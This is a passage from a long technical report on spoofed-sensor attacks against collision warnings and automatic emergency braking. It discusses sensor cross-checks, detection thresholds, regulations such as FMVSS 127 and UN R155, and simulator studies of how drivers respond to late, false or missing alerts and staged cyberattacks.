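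When the distance data was false, AEB prevented all of the accidents if it had an independent data source, but only a fifth of them if it did not. The simulated AEB starts to brake when the time to collision drops below the car's speed divided by 3.8 m/s². Suppose the car is travelling at 16.4 m/s and closing at 3 m/s on a lead vehicle 10 m ahead. The threshold is 4.3 seconds and the true time to collision is 3.3 seconds, so AEB with correct data brakes. With the corrupted data, the gap appears to be 48 m and the time to collision 16 seconds, so AEB does not brake.

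The independent source also seems to have restored the warning. With the driver and the safety checks active, the driver braked in 93.33% of the false-distance runs when AEB had the independent source, compared with 42.50% when it had the corrupted data. The simulated system calculates both the warning and the braking from the same time to collision, so correct data probably gave the driver a warning in time to act on it. In a sixth of the runs, AEB was not needed. This may be the study's most useful result for cars that only give warnings.

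The 100% figure needs some care because this AEB brakes very early. At 50 mph, behind a car doing 30 mph, it would apply 90% of its braking force at a gap of 53 m. The MathWorks rule would not turn the light red until 21 m, and a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs less than 6 m to match the other car's speed. Braking that early makes it much easier to prevent every collision, but on real roads it would probably cause a lot of phantom braking, which the study did not measure. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the independent source was always right, and did not test a particular radar or laser sensor with faults of its own.

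One row of the published results does not add up to 100%. For runs in which only the driver countered a false distance, the paper lists forward collisions in 51.17%, lane departures in 0.83% and prevented accidents in 40.00%, a total of 92%. The 51.17% is probably a misprint for 59.17%, which would bring the total to 100% and match 71 of 120 runs, whereas 51.17% of 120 is not a whole number. The 40% is probably right because it also appears in a separate set of results for different reaction times.

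### How much a faster driver helps

Chen and colleagues repeated the simulations with only the driver as protection and varied the reaction time.

| Reaction time | False distance | False path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.33% | 77.50% | 70.83% |
| 1.5 s | 55.00% | 55.83% | 70.00% |
| 2.0 s | 55.00% | 58.11% | 68.33% |
| 2.5 s | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| 3.0 s | 43.33% | 52.50% | 60.83% |
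| 3.5 s | 41.67% | 40.00% | 53.33% |

A quick reaction helped most when the car was leaving its lane. When the measured distance was false, even a driver who responded within a second prevented only about half of the accidents, presumably because the cue to brake often came too late or not at all. Small reversals in the table, such as the rise from 40.00% to 43.33%, mean little because, with 120 runs, chance alone typically moves a rate near 50% by four or five points.

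The simulated driver follows fixed rules and never misses a cue, so the rates don't predict what people would do. Even without an attack, OpenPilot crashed in 10 of 20 runs when the lead vehicle braked to a stop, although the collision warning sounded. The team tested slippery roads only with AEB that used the corrupted data, so there is no evidence that the independent source would still prevent every collision on ice.

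### When the car overrules the driver

Against the mixed attack, the driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents, but the driver, the safety checks and independent AEB together prevented only 51.67%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to AEB's priority over the driver. AEB could take over while the driver was trying to steer back into the lane, and braking does little to stop a car from drifting sideways.

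The study's results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The driver with safety checks but no AEB prevented just 38.33% of accidents, and adding AEB raised this to 50% or slightly more. So most of the loss came with the safety checks. The driver steered in 32.5% of runs both with and without the checks, but the steering was much less effective when they were on. No run combined the driver and AEB without the checks, so the study can't show how much harm the priority rule did by itself.

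It does show that protections can interfere with each other. A check that limits commands to a safe range protects against a hijacked controller, but it could also limit an emergency manoeuvre. More elaborate software did no better. The team trained a neural network to take over the steering and speed when OpenPilot's commands looked wrong, and gave it correct sensor data. In the false-distance attack, the network prevented nearly all forward collisions, but the car then left its lane in 65.83% of the runs, so only 32.50% of accidents were prevented overall.

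Production cars differ in whether the driver can override automatic braking. Mihalascu notes that many systems let the driver cancel it by steering or pressing the accelerator. This is the driver's only defence if an attacker makes the car brake on a clear road, but it is weak, because most drivers in Paula and colleagues' phantom braking experiment did not manage to override the braking. A startled driver may also press the accelerator by mistake in a real emergency and cancel braking that is needed.

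Giving the car priority in braking and the driver priority in steering might avoid the worst conflicts between them. Braking and steering can still interfere with each other, because a tyre that is braking hard has less grip left for turning.

### Having a radar is not the same as being independent

Many cars already have a second sensor. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second sensor provides this protection, using five open-source programs that combine camera and radar data. Two of the programs detect objects and three estimate distances. The team took recordings from real drives and altered one sensor's data at a time. They altered the camera data in eight ways, including blur from dirt, blur from movement and distortion from an extra lens, and the radar data in three.

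Moderate changes to the camera images severely degraded both detection and distance estimates, even though the radar data were intact. Changes to the radar data had much smaller effects. Zhou and colleagues explain that the programs draw most of their information from the detailed camera image and filter or give less weight to the sparse radar readings. In this design, the radar improves accuracy in normal conditions but can't take over when the camera fails.

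These were research programs running on recordings, with no tracker, alert rule or brakes, so the results don't show how often a production car would miss a vehicle. They do suggest that a car's protection is better judged by whether one sensor's readings can trigger a warning or braking without confirmation from the other than by how many sensors it has. Chen and colleagues add that some cars switch off their own AEB completely while driver assistance is active, so even a well-placed sensor would not help then.

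An attacker might also falsify both sensors. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) discusses this problem for cars that exchange radio messages and check them against their own sensor readings. The check fails if an attacker can both alter the messages and mislead the sensors. The paper proposes using hardware that proves a sensor's output has not changed on its way to the software, and using sensors that an attacker would have to deceive by different methods. The hardware would have stopped the direct changes that Ma and colleagues simulated, but it would not stop an attack that uses a patch or a light beside the road, because the camera would be accurately transmitting a misleading scene.

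### Checking a reading against the prediction

A Kalman filter predicts each measurement before it arrives, so it has a ready-made test for suspicious readings. The test statistic is

(measurement − prediction)² / (P + R)

where P and R are the same error variances that determine the filter's weight K. Dividing by P + R takes into account how much the measurement and the prediction would normally differ. In the earlier example, the radar reading was 1 m above the prediction, P was 1 and R was 4. The statistic is 1²/5 = 0.2, which is unremarkable, since it averages 1 when nothing is wrong.

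The designer picks a limit, and the system rejects any reading that exceeds it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the limit determines how often the system rejects a good reading. The table shows the consequences for a sensor that reports 20 times a second, again with P = 1 and R = 4.

| Limit | Good readings rejected | Per hour | Smallest sudden error rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 1% | 720 | 5.8 m |
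| 10.8 | 0.1% | 72 | 7.4 m |
| 18.9 | 0.0014% | 1 | 9.7 m |

A limit that catches smaller errors also rejects more good data. If the system just ignores each rejected reading and relies on its prediction for a twentieth of a second, 720 false rejections an hour may do no harm, but one an hour is far too many if it shows the driver a message or applies the brakes. Real sensors also produce more large errors than a normal distribution predicts, for instance when the camera measures the distance to the wrong object, so the true rates would be higher.

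A patient attacker can avoid this test. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) works out how large a single false speed reading must be to push a Kalman filter's estimate past a safety limit. The reading has to exceed

(limit − (1 − K) × current estimate) / K

With a weight K of 0.2, a single false reading has to exceed 35 m/s to push an estimate of 25 m/s past a limit of 27 m/s. A check should catch that jump of 10 m/s. But the attacker could still move the estimate by almost 2 m/s with ten readings in a row that are each wrong by only 2.2 m/s.

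The filter's prediction then gradually moves towards the false readings. The first false reading differs from the prediction by 2.2 m/s, but the tenth differs by only 0.3 m/s. A test against the prediction is therefore most sensitive at the start of a fault and can barely detect it within half a second. A comparison with the radar avoids this problem because the radar's readings don't drift towards the camera's.

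### Adding up small disagreements

A series of small errors can be caught by adding them up. Chen and colleagues used a common method of this kind to decide when their neural network should take over. It keeps a running total, S, and updates it at every step:

new S = max(0, S + δ − b)

Here δ is the size of the latest disagreement and b is an allowance for ordinary noise. The total, S, falls towards zero while disagreements stay below b and grows while they stay above it. The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold, τ. Chen and colleagues compared two sets of driving commands, but the same calculation also works for comparing two sensors.

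Suppose the camera's and the radar's closing speeds normally differ by about 0.6 m/s, and the designer sets b to 1 m/s and τ to 5 m/s. An error of 18 m/s, like the one in Ma and colleagues' attack, would set off the alarm at the first reading. A steady error of 2 m/s would add about 1 m/s to the running total at each reading and set off the alarm after six readings, or 0.3 seconds. An error of 4 m/s in a single reading would add 3 m/s, which would then fade.

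An attacker who knew these settings could keep the camera's error at 0.9 m/s and probably never trigger the alarm. If the filter gave both sensors equal weight, its estimate would be off by 0.45 m/s. For a driver closing at 10 m/s, the light would turn red at 23.1 m instead of 24.8 m, a delay of 0.17 seconds. The check limits the effect of an attack enough that a slightly earlier alert could offset it, though it can't rule out an attack.

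Lowering b or τ would tighten that limit but cause more false alarms. Fog, spray and curves make sensors disagree even when nothing is wrong, usually for several seconds at a time, and a running total picks up sustained disagreement. Designers therefore have to set b and τ using recordings of difficult conditions as well as clear ones.

When two sensors disagree, the system can tell that one is wrong but not which one. With three or more measurements of the same quantity, it can identify the one that doesn't match the others. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) describes a method for tracking systems in general that groups sensors measuring the same coordinate, such as an object's position along one axis. The method tests whether each sensor's data follow the object's actual path and passes on only the data that do. The software that combines the data can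 then assume that its inputs are sound, as a Kalman filter already does.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using disagreement between sensors as a measure of reliability, so that the system gives a doubtful sensor less weight without ignoring it completely. In a Kalman filter, this means raising R. If R rises from 4 to 36 while P stays at 1, K falls from 0.2 to 0.027, and a reading that is wrong by 15 m/s moves the estimate by 0.4 m/s instead of 3 m/s. However, the system may give less weight to the wrong sensor. If a car gave its radar less weight whenever the radar and camera disagreed, it would be easier to attack through the camera than a car without this feature.

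### What the car should do when its sensors disagree

Detecting a conflict helps only if the car then behaves differently. The simplest response is to base warnings on the more dangerous of the two readings. In the delayed-warning attack, the radar showed the gap closing at 10 m/s, so a rule that always used the higher closing speed would have turned the light red on time. But this rule would have made the false-alert attack easier, because the false camera readings would no longer have had to outweigh the radar's.

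That may be an acceptable trade-off for a warning, since a false one usually just makes the driver glance up and slow a little. It is a worse one for hard braking. Mihalascu notes that most systems already respond in stages, so a car with conflicting readings could warn the driver and prime the brakes on the evidence of one sensor, then wait for more evidence before braking hard. But an attacker who can blind one sensor could then hold back the hard braking.

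The system could also warn earlier. If the MathWorks rule allowed 1.7 seconds for the driver's reaction instead of 1.2, the light would turn red 5 m farther from the lead vehicle at a closing speed of 10 m/s, enough to offset a half-second delay. But this works only if the reading the rule uses is roughly right. If the filter wrongly estimates that the lead vehicle is pulling away, the light stays green however much reaction time the rule allows.

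A car that controls its own speed, unlike one with only a collision warning, can also drop back from the car ahead. When two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, each extra second of following distance makes up for one second of delay in braking. At 27 m/s, one second is 27 m. Dropping back gently is fairly safe even if the alarm was false, though other drivers will cut into the gap, and a car that does it often will annoy its owner.

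Finally, the car can leave the decision to a brake function with its own sensor, as in Chen and colleagues' simulations. Of these responses, this one has the best evidence. The argument for earlier warnings and longer gaps during a sensor conflict is based mainly on arithmetic, and experiments would have to test how drivers react to a car that becomes more cautious for no visible reason.

### Why automatic braking is not a complete backstop

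AEB can make up for a suppressed warning only in situations where it works. AAA's *Braking Bad* (2022) reports uneven results in rear-end and intersection tests. With a stationary vehicle ahead, AEB prevented a collision in 17 of 20 runs at 30 mph. F&I and Showroom, a trade magazine, reports that at 40 mph it did so in only 6 of 20 runs, but cut the impact speed by 62% in the rest. In simulated side impacts and left turns across oncoming traffic, the cars crashed every time, without warning the driver or slowing down.

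By November 2026, braking systems had begun to handle some intersection conflicts. Automotive Fleet reported that all four cars in AAA's latest tests passed the standardised left-turn runs, and that the three failures occurred when another vehicle turned into a car's path. Four models are too few to represent the market, and a turning vehicle is harder to handle than a lead vehicle in the same lane. The result matters here mainly because drivers cannot tell which situations the system can handle.

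Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reports that in AAA's 2025 tests, cars failed to detect an adult-sized dummy about 40% of the time after dark, and that high-visibility clothing sometimes made detection less likely. According to Claims Journal's *Cargo Vans, Work Pickups Struggled in IIHS Crash Avoidance Tests* (2026), heavier vehicles often received marginal or poor ratings. IIHS confirmed that nearly all new vehicles in that weight class now have AEB, so the share of vehicles with AEB is a poor measure of how well it works.

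All these tests used untampered sensor readings. An attack on a camera that AEB shares with the warning would add to these failures, and it would be most likely to succeed where the system has the least margin, such as at high speed or in the dark. Making AEB brake more readily would reduce these failures but increase phantom braking.

### What the rules require

The US standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB), Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, dates from May 2024. According to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*, cars must avoid contact with a lead vehicle in tests. They must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a lead vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. They must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.

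It is uncertain when this will become binding. In April, Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that lawsuits and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether, and in what form, the rule would take effect. The two-year delay that NHTSA proposed in November 2026 would also move the deadline for small manufacturers, from September 2030 to September 2032. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, so the original deadlines, starting with September 2029 for major carmakers, still stood in early December.

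NHTSA argues that the technology has progressed less than expected and is asking for data on false braking and the danger it causes. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and found it odd that the government was speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. A delay means that for more years, drivers whose warning fails will have new cars with weaker automatic braking to back them up, though a rushed deadline could put more cars on the road that brake unnecessarily.

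The proposal would also add a procedure to check that AEB can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. That would help with a failed or blocked sensor. But a sensor under attack still works and sends plausible readings, so it could pass a malfunction check.

Many other countries, unlike the United States, apply UN vehicle regulations. UN Regulation No. 152 covers AEB performance in cars and vans. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which covers cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect against those they identify, and test the protections before approval. Manufacturers must also be able to detect and respond to attacks, and keep data that would let investigators analyse them. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, focusing on the risks rated high in the assessment.

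The threats in the regulation include spoofing, in which an attacker sends a vehicle false information. A supplement in force since January 2024 improved the explanations and examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a site that tracks vehicle rules. But the regulation governs how manufacturers manage risk and doesn't set a pass mark for a particular attack. The authority has a reason to test a carmaker's defences against false camera readings if the carmaker rates them as a high risk, but might never do so if the rating is low. Similarly, the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 treats sensor integrity as part of a vehicle's cybersecurity but does not specify how to detect manipulated readings, according to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*.

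As of late 2026, neither the US standard nor the UN regulations specify a test of whether a collision warning still sounds on time when someone has manipulated one of its sensors. A laboratory could run such a test without a real attack on a moving car. It could replay a recorded approach, alter the camera's readings within fixed limits, and measure how late the warning comes and whether the brakes still respond.

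## Helping drivers catch a wrong warning

A driver who looks at the road when an alert sounds can usually tell whether the danger is real. A missing alert is harder to catch because nothing prompts the driver to look. Automatic braking can sometimes make up for a driver's mistake, but a good interface should make the mistake less likely by getting drivers to look up at every alert, decide how hard to brake from what they see, and keep checking the road when there is no alert.

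Most experiments on warning design have measured how quickly drivers respond to correct alerts. The results are still relevant to wrong alerts, because a driver who looks up sooner can dismiss a false alert sooner and has more time to react after a late one.

### Sound, vibration or both

Letting drivers feel a warning as well as hear it can speed up their responses. *Advanced driver assistance systems* (Biondi, Strayer and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 22 drivers in a simulator. The car ahead repeatedly slowed from 65 to 30 mph with its brake lights disabled. When the time to collision fell below five seconds, the system gave a tone, a vibration against the driver's palms, both, or no warning.

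| Warning | Average time until the driver braked |
|---|---|
| None | 1.77 s |
| Vibration | 0.88 s |
| Tone | 0.80 s |
| Tone and vibration | 0.63 s |

A hands-free phone conversation slowed drivers by 0.16 seconds on average but did not significantly change the benefit of the warnings. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, adding vibration to the tone saves 1.7 m, about a third of the distance lost to a half-second delay.

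These drivers responded much faster than the distracted drivers in Lee and colleagues' simulator, who began braking about 1.6 seconds after a warning. The faster drivers met the same situation many times, and their phone conversations left their eyes free to watch the road. They found the combined warning more frustrating than no warning, but not significantly more frustrating than either signal alone. However, every warning was correct, so the experiment can't show what drivers would think of a false warning that they both hear and feel.

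The kind of vibration also matters. *Driver-Vehicle Interfaces for Advanced Crash Warning Systems* (Lerner, Singer and colleagues, 2015) reports on 16 experiments for NHTSA. A pulse of the brakes or a tug of the seat belt brought distracted drivers' attention back to the road, but a vibration at the front of the seat did not do so quickly and reliably. The team tested only one version of each signal, so a different seat vibration might work better.

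A signal that drivers can feel also helps when they can't hear the alert, which to them is the same as getting no alert. On real roads, drivers often missed sounds at 65 decibels when music was playing or the front windows were open, but detected most sounds at 75 decibels. A second signal does not help if the system never issues an alert, because the same rule triggers both signals. Adding one also makes false alerts harder to ignore.

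### Sending the driver's eyes to the road

Once a warning has the driver's attention, it matters where the driver looks first. *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology* (Smith, Bakowski and Witt, 2008) reports US government-funded research at the car parts maker Delphi that compared two visual warnings for distracted drivers in a simulator. One was an icon on a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's forward view. The other used quick red flashes to draw the eyes towards the centre of the road, then disappeared, leaving only the road to look at. Half of the drivers in each group also heard a tone.

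Drivers crashed in 5 of 19 events with the flashes, 6 of 19 with the icon and 12 of 20 with neither. The crash counts for the two displays are too close to show which prevents more crashes, but drivers released the accelerator almost half a second sooner with the flashes than with the icon. A likely reason is that drivers have to look at an icon and interpret it before they look at the road.

The team also tried showing a large icon on the centre console, where the distracted drivers were looking, in addition to the flashes and a tone. The icon did not help. Drivers released the accelerator after 1.51 seconds with it and 1.36 seconds without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

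Directing drivers' eyes to the road is especially useful when an alert is false, because they can see whether there is a hazard. If the road is clear, a forged alert may only make them glance up. A detailed message can instead keep their eyes on the display, as a warning about a broken-down vehicle did in the earlier experiment. The flashes can't help when an alert is missing, because the car wouldn't produce them. Smith and colleagues measured only safety in this experiment, so their results don't show how annoying drivers would find the flashes in daily use.

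### Warning earlier or in stages

The same programme measured how much distracted drivers gain from an earlier alert. The alert came either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds after the car ahead started braking at 3.7 m/s². Drivers with the earlier alert began braking after 2.26 seconds, compared with 3.11 seconds for the others. This difference was statistically significant. None of the nine drivers with the earlier alert crashed, while two of the ten with the later one did, but the groups are too small for a firm conclusion about crashes.

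A system can also give an early caution followed by an urgent alarm. In an earlier experiment, Smith and colleagues tested a system that said "lead vehicle braking" as a caution when the driver was busy with another task. The caution helped distracted drivers respond to moderate braking. When the car ahead braked harder, giving the urgent alarm sooner worked better than adding a spoken caution. Drivers doing a visual task trusted the version with the spoken caution most and found it the most useful, but they rated it more annoying than the other two adaptive versions.

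An early caution could also protect against a delayed alarm. If it sounded 1.5 seconds before the red light in the MathWorks rule, a driver closing at 10 m/s would hear it at 39.8 m, rather than waiting for the red light at 24.8 m. In the delayed-warning attack that Ma and colleagues simulated, the false readings began at about that distance, so the caution would probably have come on time. The attacker could start earlier, but would then have to sustain the false readings for longer, giving the car more time to detect them.

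A two-stage warning helps with late and missing alerts only if the system has the right data when the caution is due. If the sensors never detect the vehicle ahead, neither stage will trigger. The extra 15 m of warning distance would also produce more unnecessary alerts, because the system would respond to more vehicles that are about to turn off. Abe's experiments suggest that drivers used to early alarms do worse when one is missing. The caution therefore needs to be gentle enough to tolerate and to encourage drivers to look up rather than wait for the next stage.

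### Adapting alerts to where the driver is looking

An early alert is most useful to someone who isn't watching the road. Smith and colleagues tested this by giving each driver one surprise braking event, with or without a distracting visual task. The table combines results for drivers who followed one and two seconds behind the car ahead.

| Driver | Crashes with no warning | Crashes with flashes | Crashes with flashes and a tone |
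|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 3 of 17 |
| Watching the road | 3 of 19 | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The warnings made a large difference to distracted drivers but had no clear benefit for attentive ones, which supports adapting the alerts to the driver's attention. One version the team tested warned distracted drivers up to 1.5 seconds earlier than usual and attentive drivers up to 0.5 seconds later. If these maximum shifts were applied to the MathWorks rule at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the light would turn red at 39.8 m for a distracted driver and 19.8 m for an attentive one.

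Drivers with a visual task rated this version the least annoying, at about 2 on a seven-point scale. Another version gave attentive drivers no alerts, which removed all 69 that would otherwise have sounded but also appeared to slow these drivers' response when the car ahead braked hard. Drivers with a visual task considered it less useful and trusted it less than the other two adaptive versions.

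Adapting alerts to the driver's attention can reduce false and unnecessary alerts for attentive drivers and give distracted drivers more time when an alert is late. However, if the system suppresses alerts for attentive drivers, a driver who sees a hazard and hears nothing cannot tell whether the system has failed or withheld the alert, and loses a chance to discover a fault before it matters. Suppression also removes unnecessary alerts with visible causes, which seem to preserve trust better than alerts without a visible cause. Softening or delaying alerts for attentive drivers is therefore safer than removing them.

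In these studies, the experimenters started the distracting task, so the system did not have to detect distraction. A real car has to infer it, usually with a camera. If the car wrongly classifies a distracted driver as watching the road, it could delay or suppress an alert that the driver needs.

### Showing what the system can detect

Many cars show a picture of a vehicle when they detect one ahead. If no picture appears when a car is plainly in front, an attentive driver can see that the system has missed it. Over weeks of driving, drivers could learn which vehicles the system tends to miss. The picture is silent, so it should cause little annoyance, but it gives drivers another reason to look down.

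A picture would reveal little in the delayed-warning attack, because the system never lost track of the lead vehicle. Drivers would also have to look at the road to compare it with the picture, and a driver already watching the road needs the alert less. A picture could help with a false alert by showing what triggered it, but if the trigger was a phantom vehicle, the picture might make the alert more convincing.

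A car can also notify the driver directly when its sensing is impaired. Lerner and colleagues recommend that drivers be able to see whether a warning system is present and working, because they may rely on a system they wrongly believe is on. Written material such as owner's manuals improved understanding only slightly. Clear labels, familiar words and a display placed where drivers expect it worked better.

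A status message must not sound like a collision alarm. Lerner and colleagues identified four features that make a sound seem urgent, including a high enough pitch and a fast tempo. In a simulator, drivers classified sounds with all four features as alarms more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 10% for sounds with none. A message just before an alarm did not necessarily slow drivers' responses if it stopped when the alarm began. Interference seemed least likely when the message and the alarm were at least a second apart and one used sound while the other used touch.

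Messages are too slow to replace a collision warning. Ban and Jeon (2025), in *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks*, studied 45 people in a simulated car that did not require them to watch the road. A beep and an on-screen message of about 25 words announced each staged cyber-attack, and participants responded by pressing a pedal.

| What the participant was doing | Average response time | Awareness of the road situation (out of 100) |
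|---|---|---|
| No other task | 3.79 s | 84 |
| Typing | 4.57 s | 29 |
| Typing and playing a word game | 4.62 s | 30 |

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap would shrink by 38 m in even the fastest group's average time, which is more than the distance at which the MathWorks light turns red. A message about impaired sensing therefore has to come before a dangerous approach begins. It suits fog or a blocked camera better than an attack that lasts less than two seconds. It mainly helps with missing alerts, by letting the driver know that the lack of an alert is no longer a sign of safety. If the message appears too often without a visible reason, drivers will probably learn to ignore it.

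In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues tested whether explanations help drivers understand attacks on a more automated car. In their preliminary results, the benefit seemed to depend on the type of attack. An explanation may help only if the car can identify what has gone wrong, which is difficult when the false readings look normal.

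### How drivers respond to staged attacks

Several teams have staged attacks on a car to see how the driver responds. In *A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems*, Wang, Parker and colleagues (2024) recruited 32 drivers aged 18 to 26. Each driver experienced three events: a siren with no emergency vehicle nearby, warning lights that flickered on the dashboard, and a car that suddenly weaved between lanes.

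The team divided the drivers into four groups of eight, which received training, warning messages, both or neither. Immediately before the staged attacks, drivers in the training groups spent 10 to 15 minutes on 12 slides that explained how attacks happen and quizzed them on how to respond. Each event lasted two to four seconds, but the warning messages appeared about five seconds after it began, when it was already over.

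The table shows how far average speed fell after each event, in miles per hour. Each column covers half of the drivers.

| Event | Trained | Untrained | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siren | 12.9 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 8.9 |
| Dashboard lights | 6.3 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Weaving | 14.7 | 9.8 | 15.4 | 9.4 |

Only two of these differences were statistically significant. Training made drivers slow down more after the dashboard lights, and messages made them slow down more after the weaving. The message for the weaving car told drivers to slow down and prepare to pull over, while the other messages said only that their comfort might suffer and that they might be distracted. The specific instructions may explain why only this message had a significant effect, although the weaving was also the most alarming event.

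Slowing down can be the wrong response to a wrong warning. After the siren, trained drivers spent 27% of the time braking harder than 0.45g, compared with 11% for untrained drivers. The trained drivers also checked their mirrors or changed their grip on the wheel less often, about five times compared with eight. Hard braking with fewer mirror checks is close to what an attacker wants from a false collision alert when another car is following closely. Training for collision warnings should therefore teach drivers to look first and brake only if they see a reason to.

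Parker, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, analysed video of the same drivers. Trained drivers were more likely to pull over, while those who received messages looked at them but did not necessarily act. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Driving Style on Responses to Unexpected Vehicle Cyberattacks*, found that drivers more drawn to new and intense experiences tended to respond more safely. This study also appears to use the same experiment, so the three papers are not independent evidence that training works.

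In a later and stronger test of training, Petkac (2026), in *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, randomly assigned drivers to training about attacks or to a placebo programme. The trained drivers looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the car more steadily than the placebo group. The placebo makes it less likely that they did better just because they had received some kind of training.

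### Knowing about an attack and acting on it

The best evidence from a real road comes from *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, in which 50 people drove a medium heavy-duty truck. The researchers staged an attack on the instrument cluster at the same place on each drive. On average, drivers who knew nothing about a possible attack took 30.3 seconds to react, those who knew that one might happen took 16.1 seconds, and those who had also been told to respond by checking the surroundings, slowing down and pulling over took 7.5 seconds.

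Every driver who received instructions stopped. Among drivers without professional training, the instructions and advance notice together reduced the average stopping distance from 828 to 224 m. For professionals, it fell from 520 to 254 m. These are large improvements, but researchers had warned these drivers about an attack on that drive. Someone who took a course months earlier would probably be less prepared. Taking 7.5 seconds to respond would also be far too slow when the gap to another vehicle is closing, though drivers might react faster to a more urgent problem.

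Drivers who notice a cyberattack may still not respond to it. In *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, Aliebrahimi (2022) tested 20 drivers in a simulated car with partial automation.

| Staged attack | Drivers who noticed | Drivers who stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light aimed at the windscreen | 19 | 13 |
| Altered stop sign | 15 | 10 |
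| Flickering instrument panel | 19 | 0 |
| Manipulated traffic lights | 19 | 14 |

Aliebrahimi treated stopping as the safest response to every attack. This seems right when the driver can't see through the windscreen, but less obviously so when a panel flickers and the car otherwise drives normally. The drivers who kept going may have judged that the problem did not affect their safety.

Three of the ten drivers who stopped at the altered stop sign had not noticed anything wrong with it. They took over because they saw that the car was not going to stop. A driver can likewise catch a missing collision alert by seeing that the gap is closing, without knowing whether a fault or an attack is the cause.

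### The attack that these studies did not stage

None of these experiments tested a collision alert that stayed silent or came half a second late. Sirens, flickering panels and weaving cars attract attention by themselves, but the delayed-warning attack gives the driver no such cue. The results are therefore better evidence of how drivers respond to a strange event than of whether they would detect a wrong collision warning.

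Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, come closest by including a silent failure. In their simulator, 37 people completed drives, doing a word puzzle while the car steered and controlled its own speed. In one drive, the turn signals failed to appear on the displays when the car overtook. In another, a ransom demand filled the central screen. Six drivers took control after the silent failure and nine after the ransom demand, a difference that was not statistically significant.

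After the ransom demand, 24 drivers returned to their puzzle, compared with 32 after the silent failure. One driver saw the demand, took control and crashed, all within about four seconds. A dramatic message can therefore be dangerous itself, although one crash isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen. The silent failure did not affect the car's driving, so it was much less dangerous than a missing collision alert.

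The reliance experiments provide better evidence about silent alerts. They did not present the failures as attacks, but a driver experiences the same silence whatever the cause. In Mahr and colleagues' experiment, most drivers did not respond to the first obstacle that appeared without a warning. It is still unknown whether training or a better interface would have changed that.

An experiment could answer this question by training groups of drivers in different ways, then giving each driver one surprise emergency while distracted, with a correct, late or missing alert. It would need many more drivers than the studies of staged attacks. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, drivers crashed in 22.5% of events with a late warning and 8.8% with an early one. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 105 drivers in each group, compared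 with eight in Wang and colleagues' study.

### Monitoring the driver's attention

Driver monitoring can prompt a distracted driver to look up even when an attack has silenced the collision alert, because it does not depend on the forward camera. A separate camera inside the car typically tracks the driver's head and eyes, and the system warns the driver if they look away for too long.

The case for monitoring is strong because inattention is common before crashes. Smith and colleagues cite a study that recorded drivers of 100 cars in ordinary traffic. The driver had been paying attention to the road ahead in only one of 14 collisions with a lead vehicle.

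The EU's General Safety Regulation has required a distraction warning in newly approved car models since July 2024 and extends the requirement to all new cars from July 2026. The system must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, or for six seconds at speeds between 20 and 50 km/h. Euro NCAP has also credited driver monitoring in its ratings since 2023.

A calculation shows how such a limit could help when an alert is missing. Suppose a driver closing at 10 m/s could recognise the danger from 50 m away, reacts in 1.2 seconds and can brake at 7 m/s². The driver closes 12 m while reacting and 7.1 m while braking, so to avoid a crash they must look up before the gap falls to 19.1 m, which gives them 3.1 seconds. The table shows the chance that a driver who glances up only briefly between spells of looking down will do so in that time.

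| Length of each spell of looking down | Chance of looking up in time |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 100% |
| 3.5 s | 88% |
| 6 s | 52% |
| 10 s | 31% |

The calculation optimistically assumes that each brief glance is enough to recognise the danger. It still shows that a distraction warning can substantially protect drivers without detecting the car ahead. The warning doesn't protect them against a false collision alert, except that a driver who is already watching the road can dismiss the alert sooner.

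The drawback of distraction warnings is that they add another source of alerts. A driver who looks at a phone for several seconds at a time could hear them on every trip, although true collision emergencies are rare. Drivers may also learn to look up just long enough to avoid the warning. IIHS has found that people using partial automation quickly learn to get around its limits on inattention.

A camera can measure where a driver is looking more easily than what the driver is thinking about. In the study of 100 cars, two of 15 rear-end crashes happened just after the driver seemed to be lost in thought or daydreaming. Smith and colleagues found no clear benefit to drivers when the system adapted its alerts to purely mental distraction.

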